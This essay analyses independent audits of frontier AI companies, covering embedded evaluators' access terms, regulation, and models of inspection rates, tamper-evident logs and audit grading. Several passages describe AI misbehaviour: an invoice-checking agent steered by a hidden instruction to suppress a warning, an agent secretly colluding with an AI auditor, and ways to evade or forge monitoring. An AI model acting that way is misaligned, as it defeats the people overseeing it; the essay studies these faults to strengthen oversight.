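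Anthropic compares METR's role to the role of examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied that banks get teams of examiners who follow processes established over decades. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

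Krell is right about the workload. If one person would need about 65 working years to read the transcripts from the Hugging Face investigation, six people would need about eleven. So METR will have to sample, or rely on AI analysts that may share the blind spots of the agents they review. METR is also at Anthropic by invitation, without the legal powers of a bank examiner.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator before METR arrived. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

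In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture's partnership with Anthropic is hard to reconcile with that principle. Nobody has shown that the partnership has influenced Accenture's findings, but a harsh report could cost the firm more than its assessment fee. Anthropic acknowledges that the industry hasn't settled standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding, and is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

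In thezvi's view, Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, and a supplier that helps to debug a training run has some stake in the result. But according to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined, which suggests that the company values its independence.

### The terms side by side

In every arrangement in the table, the company chose the assessor, and the evidence comes from systems the company runs. No outsider is publicly known to hold copies or hashes of the logs. The last column gives the author's judgement of the closest AI Assurance Level.

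| Assessment | Who pays | What the assessor can use | Who publishes | What the company can keep back | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI (pilot) | Unclear | Internal code, documentation, some technical staff | The assessors, in a broad summary | Sensitive information, with no independent disclosure of redactions | AAL-1 |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Unclear | Relevant code, training data, saved model versions, approved staff | Apollo, in two reports | Confidential evidence and unconfirmed staff statements; Apollo can explain the effect | AAL-2, for four claims |
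| METR at OpenAI | Unclear | Model versions and records from one training run | METR, after redaction | Confidential information | AAL-2, for one run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Unclear | Selected models, alignment tests and results, safety documents, researchers | Transluce, after redaction | Confidential information and results on internal-only models | AAL-1 |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | Internal workings of models during training | Goodfire, but mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Confidential information | Below AAL-1, because it is mostly technical help |
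| METR at Anthropic | Unclear | Tools and staff, roughly as an employee would | METR, with no veto by Anthropic | Narrow categories; METR can describe removals | AAL-2 |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Training, staff and development, as an employee would | Reporting standards unsettled | Unclear | AAL-2 at most |

The summer pilot gave two people deep access, but they had only three weeks and covered only one subject, so it is closer to AAL-1 than its access suggests. METR's work at Anthropic comes closest to AAL-3. To reach that level, it would still need full access to every model, compute accounting with cryptographic proof of origin, and continuous automated monitoring over several years.

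Readers of an AAL-2 report have to assume that the company isn't actively deceiving the assessor. Apollo wants employee-level access that would remain effective even if the developer tried to hide unfavourable information, but its agreement with OpenAI doesn't provide this. Even employee-level access wouldn't protect an assessor against false records, because those records would mislead many employees too.

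### Are the limits on access reasonable?

AI companies worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, CNA reported. OpenAI handled this risk in the summer pilot by accompanying the researchers on site and giving them devices that never left the premises. For the November agreements, OpenAI said it wanted to balance deep access with security and confidentiality.

OpenAI also told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It promised access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

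Security concerns justify making assessors use company laptops and supervised rooms. They are a weaker reason for the company to choose which employees an assessor may meet, because an assessor who can read training code and query unreleased models has already seen some of the company's most sensitive secrets. Anthropic has similar secrets to protect and still lets METR talk to its staff freely. GovAI's September 2026 paper *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that working inside the company gives assessors more access under stronger security controls.

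OpenAI has a better case for limiting publication, since a report that explains how to evade a monitor could help an attacker. OpenAI's September principles also give companies time to fix problems before assessors publish. An opinion piece in Financial Express accepts such reasons for secrecy but argues that an independent reviewer with security expertise should decide what to withhold. Under that proposal, the company could still correct errors but couldn't use a dispute about wording to suppress a finding.

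### The dismissed safety researchers

OpenAI fired three safety researchers before it announced the November agreements. All three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, according to thezvi. One was Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside investigators.

According to thezvi, OpenAI ostensibly dismissed the researchers for sharing information inappropriately in an outside collaboration on safety. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were justified without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI's rules allowed.

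All three now see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. Korbak called the promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, recalled watching auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access and asking colleagues why these negotiations were happening after Altman's public commitment. Former employees may hold a grudge, but the published terms support their main complaint. Unlike employees, auditors are restricted to approved lists of colleagues and have no access to Slack.

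Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, they could also discourage other staff from talking to assessors. In the earlier example of 20 insiders who act independently, cutting each person's yearly chance of reporting a violation from 2% to 1% would lower the yearly chance of at least one report from 33% to 18%.

### What the rules require

The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 commits Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI to independent outside assessment. OpenAI presents its four agreements as support for that commitment. Tom's Guide notes that the companies keep considerable control over what outside assessors see, which risks the assessors investigate and what becomes public.

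The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary too. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models that may pose systemic risks. They can skip this in some cases, for instance when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or when they have searched and found no qualified evaluator. The evaluations look at models, so they don't cover everything an audit would.

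ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard from 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies' AI management systems. Certification is mainly evidence that a company has suitable procedures and follows them. It wouldn't establish whether a particular job log was true.

Two California bills from 2025 addressed auditors. SB 813, as introduced, would have had the state designate private verifiers and given the developers they certified some protection from lawsuits, an arrangement much like the market that Scholl criticised. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state, which would also collect complaints about them. New York's RAISE Act focuses on developers' safety frameworks and their reports of serious incidents. An auditor could compare those reports with a company's logs and ask about any incident that appears in only one.

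The strictest rules on independence come from Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Auditors can't have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and they must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. Their fee can't depend on the result. If a similar rule applied to embedded evaluators, Accenture might have to choose between assessing Anthropic and advising it on related work.

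The act also requires platforms to give auditors access to all relevant data and premises. Auditors still depend on the platform for much of that data, so they can miss a file they don't know exists. Meta's clean-up of its Ad Library shows that even a public database can give a misleading picture of a platform.

A court can demand documents that an invited assessor might never see. ITPro reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI's agreement with Apollo covers only certain models and periods, so it may exclude some of those incidents. The lawsuit could reveal them, though probably much later than an assessor with full access would have.

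## How should an audit regime be designed around these failures?

A regulator with a limited budget may have to choose between appointing auditors itself and paying for tamper-evident logs. Ghanem and Al-Bander compare such choices in a model that grades each audit from 0 to 3 on three scales:

- Control is about who the auditor answers to. A system that reviews itself gets 0, an internal team 1, an outside firm that the auditee pays 2, and an auditor that a regulator or other third party appoints and pays 3.
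- Technology is about what the auditor shares with the audited system. An auditor that uses the same AI model family and tools gets 0. One that uses another vendor's model and tools gets 2, and one that adds fixed-rule checks and a separate data path gets 3.
- Evidence uses the grades for logs described earlier, from the system's own account (0) to attested records (3).

In their example, the audited party is an AI agent that checks a company's invoices. Four things can go wrong. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note may make the agent suppress a warning, a duplicate invoice may name a different payee, an operator may rewrite the log, or the agent may secretly coordinate with an AI auditor. The table shows how often each audit finds and reports a fault that the agent missed. An audit's worst case is the fault it is least likely to report.

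| Audit | Control, technology, evidence | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reviews itself | 0, 0, 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Internal team, same model family, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 3.0% | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model family, tamper-evident logs | 2, 0, 2 | 29.2% | 8.9% |
| Regulator's auditor, separate technology, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 46.5% | 0% |
| Suggested minimum for high-risk systems | 2, 2, 2 | 56.9% | 45.8% |
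| Internal team, separate technology, attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 55.8% | 51.6% |
| Outside firm, separate technology, attested records | 2, 3, 3 | 83.7% | 77.3% |
| Regulator's auditor, separate technology, attested records | 3, 3, 3 | 93.0% | 85.9% |

The regulator's auditor who reads the provider's logs reports 85.9% of the hidden instructions and all the duplicate invoices. But the people who run the agent can edit those logs, so this auditor cannot detect a rewritten log or secret coordination.

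The average of 46.5% would be a fair guide if all four faults happened by accident and equally often, but someone trying to avoid being caught will choose the fault the audit can't detect. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore use a weakest-link rule, in which an audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. In their test of all 64 combinations of grades, averaging overstated the worst-case result in 92% of combinations, and taking the lowest grade overstated it in 27%.

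The rule is still crude because it gives an overall grade of 1 to both the regulator's auditor with the provider's logs and the internal team with attested records, though their worst cases are 0% and 51.6%, so readers need to see all three grades.

These percentages depend on values that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose and that nobody has measured. The outside firm's 77.3%, for example, assumes that it notices 85.9% of the hardest faults and reports 90% of what it notices. Under a more cautious assumption about its technology, the result falls to 45.8%. The zero for the provider's logs is more robust because it depends only on the assumption that such logs can't reveal two of the faults.

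A regulator can also use the model to decide what to improve first. An audit graded 1 on every scale has a worst case of zero. Raising control or technology to 3 leaves it at zero, but raising evidence to 3 brings it to 17.4%.

To hide a training run, a provider must write a false record before committing to it, a fault that isn't among the four. When Ghanem and Al-Bander add this fault, every audit without attested records, including the minimum they suggest for high-risk systems, has a worst case of zero.

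### How often should inspectors come?

Good evidence deters nobody if inspectors never look at it. Suppose a company gains g from a violation that nobody catches. If inspectors catch it, the company loses the gain and pays a fine F. Inspectors come with probability p and always recognise a violation, so on average the violation earns

(1 − p)g − pF.

A company that complies earns zero, so inspections deter violations when

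p > g / (g + F).

With a gain of 10 and a fine of 90, inspectors have to come more than 10% of the time.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) applies the same reasoning to people who misstate facts to get benefits or credit. In one of its examples, Virginia drivers caught evading a toll must pay the toll plus a fee of up to $100. With a $5 toll and the full fee, evading costs more on average than paying the toll once the state catches more than one evader in 21.

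If the monitoring is compromised with probability c, an inspection finds the violation only in the remaining cases. The required rate becomes

p > g / ((g + F)(1 − c)).

At c = 50%, the inspection rate needed in the example rises from 10% to 20%, and at c = 80% it rises to 50%. Above c = 90%, no inspection rate deters the company, because even constant inspections would catch it less than 10% of the time.

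A larger fine can compensate up to a point. At c = 95%, constant inspections would work with a fine above 190. But a larger fine also gives violators more reason to tamper with the monitoring, which may raise c further.

The formula also gives the inspection rate each cluster needs. If a hidden run on a large cluster would gain the company 30 instead of 10, inspectors have to visit that cluster more than 25% of the time. Inspecting every cluster at the same rate would either waste visits on the small ones or fail to deter violations at the large ones.

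Regulators should probably announce how intensively they will inspect and keep only the dates secret. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models an auditor who checks whether AI companies have removed people's data from trained models on request. The auditor gets better value by committing to an inspection level in advance, because companies adjust their behaviour to the commitment. Without one, the auditor is tempted to inspect less as companies behave better, as in Agarwal and colleagues' model of enforcement.

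### Surprise visits

A training run that lasts six weeks gives inspectors several chances to walk in on it. If they visit in any given week with probability w,

chance of a visit during the run = 1 − (1 − w)^6.

A 10% chance of a visit requires w to be about 1.7%, or roughly one visit a year. At c = 50%, the chance has to be 20%, which takes two visits a year. The number of visits needed rises quickly if the fine is small. If the fine is no larger than the gain, the chance of a visit has to exceed 50% even with perfect monitoring, which takes about six visits a year.

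Advance notice makes these visits less effective, because a company with a week's warning could pause the run, move the saved model elsewhere and relabel the chips as idle. If it can hide half of its violations this way, the required visit rate doubles from 10% to 20%. If compromised monitoring independently hides half of the rest, the rate doubles again to 40%.

Brundage and colleagues include short-notice inspections only at AAL-4. These inspections could be useful earlier, because they need no new technology. But the inspectors' passes, security checks and escorts have to be ready beforehand, or a delay at the gate will warn the company being audited.

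### Testing the monitoring

Planting violations measures how much a monitor misses, and attacking the monitor helps estimate c. Brundage and colleagues want independent teams to try to forge attestations, get around the monitoring and build hidden systems.

These tests should include the people who respond to alerts. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert, but staff on call let the agents' test continue. If a monitor flags 95% of planted violations and staff act on 60% of the flags, the company stops only 57% of the violations.

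The auditor should give the regulator a commitment to the list of planted violations before the test starts. Otherwise, a company caught with a real hidden run could claim it was part of the test.

A monitor that flags every job never misses a violation, so Ghanem and Al-Bander want audit reports to give the miss rate and the false-alarm rate together, wherever somebody has measured them. Their example is Certisyn, which ran its verification tool on 60 clean cases and got no false alarms. The true rate could still be almost 5%, which would mean nearly 50 false alarms a week on a cluster that runs 1,000 jobs in that time. Staff would probably start to ignore them.

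### Conclusions that lapse

Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings lapse automatically. Each certificate would then have to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and which changes would require a new review. Information security and aviation already use versions of this rule, but there is no agreement on how large a change to an AI system must be to require a new review.

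The wording of an audit claim determines what can make it lapse. "The company carried out no undisclosed run between January and June" remains true if the company buys new chips in July, but it lapses if somebody discovers in July that the March chip inventory was wrong. "The company is carrying out no undisclosed runs" can lapse for either reason.

A lapsed conclusion means that the auditor no longer vouches for the claim, not that the company has broken a rule. Readers need to distinguish the two, because honest companies will often trigger a lapse. If a certificate depends on 20 conditions and each has a 1% chance per week of a harmless interruption, the certificate will lapse in about 18% of weeks. Short grace periods for minor interruptions would prevent some of these lapses.

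Somebody also has to announce the lapse, and the company has little reason to do so. It would be safer to make certificates expire every week unless the auditor renews them. A broken data feed would then end the certificate without anyone having to report it.

### When a company refuses access

A company that is violating the rules may prefer refusing an inspection to failing one. Suppose a violator gains 10, and being inspected would cost it 100, the lost gain plus a fine of 90. If it can refuse, keep the gain and pay a penalty of only 20, it will refuse, and inspections will deter violations only if they are attempted more than half the time. To keep the required rate at 10%, the penalty for refusing without good reason has to be at least 100, the full cost of getting caught.

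Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, with a fair process for settling disputes. They cite two auditing standards, ISA 705 and AS 3105, as precedents. However, the PCAOB's *AS 3105* is milder. When an audit is restricted, the auditor may have to qualify the opinion (add a reservation) or disclaim it (give no opinion). The auditor withholds assurance without concluding that the accounts are wrong.

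An AI audit regime could have the auditor report that a refusal prevents a conclusion and leave any penalty to the regulator, which would impose one if an arbitrator found the refusal unjustified.

Protecting companies' secrets during audits makes a refusal of access stronger evidence of a violation, because innocent companies have less reason to refuse. Suppose one company in ten has a violation, and half of the violators refuse access. If 10% of innocent companies also refuse because they fear leaks, a company that refuses has a 36% chance of having a violation. If secure rooms and devices reduce innocent refusals to 1%, that chance rises to 85%.

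Ghanem and Al-Bander similarly cap the audit's technology grade at 1 if either side won't disclose which models and tools it uses.

### A regime for undisclosed training runs

In the earlier example, the company had 10,000 chips and the audit covered 1,000 hours. The auditor found 0.4 million unexplained chip-hours and, after allowing for errors, could be 95% confident that the true figure was below 1.12 million. Suppose the agreed threshold is 1.5 million chip-hours. The company could try to hide a run of that size in several ways.

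| How to hide the run | Evidence against it | Who holds the evidence | Who has to collude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record it as customer traffic | Attestations and repeated samples of customer jobs | The auditor | The company and the chip maker, or the company and every auditor |
| Record it as idle time | Electricity readings | The electricity supplier | The company and the supplier |
| Change the log later | Daily log roots, each signed by at least four of five witnesses | The witnesses | The company and three witnesses |
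| Use chips outside the inventory | Delivery records and cloud bills | Chip sellers and cloud providers | The company and one seller or provider |

Sampling works well against the first method because the run is so large. If half of the 3 million chip-hours recorded as customer traffic were really training, a random sample of ten would include at least one hour of training 99.9% of the time. Even if the auditor had only a 50% chance of recognising each sampled hour of training, the sample would expose the training 94% of the time.

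The weakest-link rule applies to the last column. Rewriting the log takes four parties, but this adds little protection if the company needs only one partner to hide the chips. The company needs no partner if it rents chips from a provider the auditor never asks. To close this gap, a regulator could require every large chip seller and cloud provider to report its biggest customers. The regime would then withstand any party acting alone, but some pairs could still defeat it. Rewards for whistleblowers would make such pairs less stable.

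If the audit finds no problems, the auditor could write: "We found no undisclosed training run above 1.5 million chip-hours in this period. This assumes that the chip inventory is complete and that the chip maker's signing keys are secure."

If part of the log no longer matches the roots that the witnesses hold, the auditor should first look for other evidence about the period that part covers. Accountants do the same when they can't watch a client count its stock. Under PCAOB's *AI 23* ("AI" stands for auditing interpretation), the audit has no significant limitation if alternative procedures satisfy the auditor. An AI auditor should still mention the mismatch, because it may be a sign of tampering.

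If no other evidence exists, the auditor can count the missing time as hidden training:

- One missing day adds up to 0.24 million chip-hours. The 95% limit rises from 1.12 million to 1.36 million, so the conclusion still holds.
- Three missing days add up to 0.72 million. The limit rises to 1.84 million, and the auditor can no longer rule out a run above the threshold.
- If most of the log is unreliable, the auditor has no basis for a conclusion and should disclaim it.

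With three days missing, the auditor could give a qualified conclusion. In accounting, such a conclusion states that the accounts are fair "except for" the effects of a particular matter (Center for Audit Quality, 2020). The auditor could say that the evidence rules out runs above 1.84 million chip-hours, but not runs between the agreed 1.5 million and that figure.

The auditor can make any of these statements without knowing why the log broke, but the cause does affect the penalty. If the company signed two conflicting versions of the same day's log, the auditor can report the tampering as a violation even without evidence of a hidden run.

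### What the regime costs

Brundage and colleagues estimated costs and readiness in January 2026, and described the cost figures as loose and very uncertain.

| Level | Estimated cost | Expected readiness |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | $300,000 to $600,000 per audit | Already possible |
| AAL-2 | $1 million or more per audit | Early to mid-2026, with better protection for company secrets and more standard methods |
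| AAL-3 | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, if large investments began soon |
| AAL-4 | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, on the same condition |

The two highest levels share one cost estimate, but AAL-4 would presumably cost more, since it adds several separate audit teams and tests that destroy hardware. Money still may not be the main obstacle. If a chip costs $2 an hour to run, 10,000 chips cost about $175 million a year, and a $5 million audit would add about 3%.

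Security is harder to achieve because every auditor with access to model weights could leak them or have them stolen. Companies can reduce this risk by dividing their secrets among auditors, but then even an honest auditor sees only some of them. Brundage and colleagues also suggest data diodes, devices that let information flow in only one direction. A diode could send the auditor a few agreed measurements from a data centre without giving an attacker a way in.

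Tamper-evident logs can create a privacy problem because they preserve any personal data they contain. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend sealing only the records that a conclusion depends on. This protects users, but the auditor has to decide in advance which records will matter, and a company could then put false entries in the others.

False accusations harm honest companies and weaken deterrence. Suppose 5% of inspections of honest companies wrongly find a violation. With a fine of 90 and an inspection rate of 20%, an honest company loses 0.9 on average in each period. This makes compliance less valuable and, at c = 50%, raises the inspection rate needed for deterrence from 20% to about 22%. A second team could confirm each finding before the regulator imposes a fine. If the teams' mistakes were independent and equally common, this would cut the false-accusation rate to 0.25%, but some real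 violators would escape because the second team missed what the first had found.

Qualified auditors are scarce, which makes strict independence rules harder to follow. Other industries often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. A firm whose only clients were five AI companies paying equal fees would get 20% from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that audit firms could take on other kinds of clients. Many experts also own shares in AI companies. The proposal would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but let other team members take part if they disclose theirs.

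Lawsuits could make the shortage worse. An audit firm is usually much smaller than the AI company it examines, so it may turn down the riskiest systems to avoid being sued. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice.

### Should modest audits start now?

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI companies and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. An AAL-1 audit can find obvious safety failures and dangerous capabilities that show up in standard tests. It also gives auditors practice and shows which records are missing. Waiting for AAL-3 would leave the public with little more than the companies' own accounts.

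Critics can reply that a modest audit may do harm if readers expect too much of it. Suppose the chance of a violation is 10% before the audit, and a customer takes precautions that halve the damage from any violation but drops them after seeing a clean report.

If an audit would catch a dangerous capability 60% of the time, a clean report lowers the chance that the capability is present from 10% to 4.3%. Without an audit, the customer takes precautions that halve the risk, so its expected loss is 5% of the full damage. If it drops the precautions after a clean report, its expected loss is 4.3%, which is slightly better. But an AAL-1 audit can't detect an undisclosed training run, so that risk stays at 10%, and dropping the precautions doubles the customer's expected loss from 5% to 10%.

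The same audit is therefore useful for one claim and harmful for the other. Listing the untested claims on the first page of the report would help, as long as customers and regulators kept their precautions in case those claims were false. Legal protection given in return for an audit should likewise cover only the claims the audit tested. Brundage and colleagues warn that granting a broad liability shield in exchange for a shallow audit by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off.
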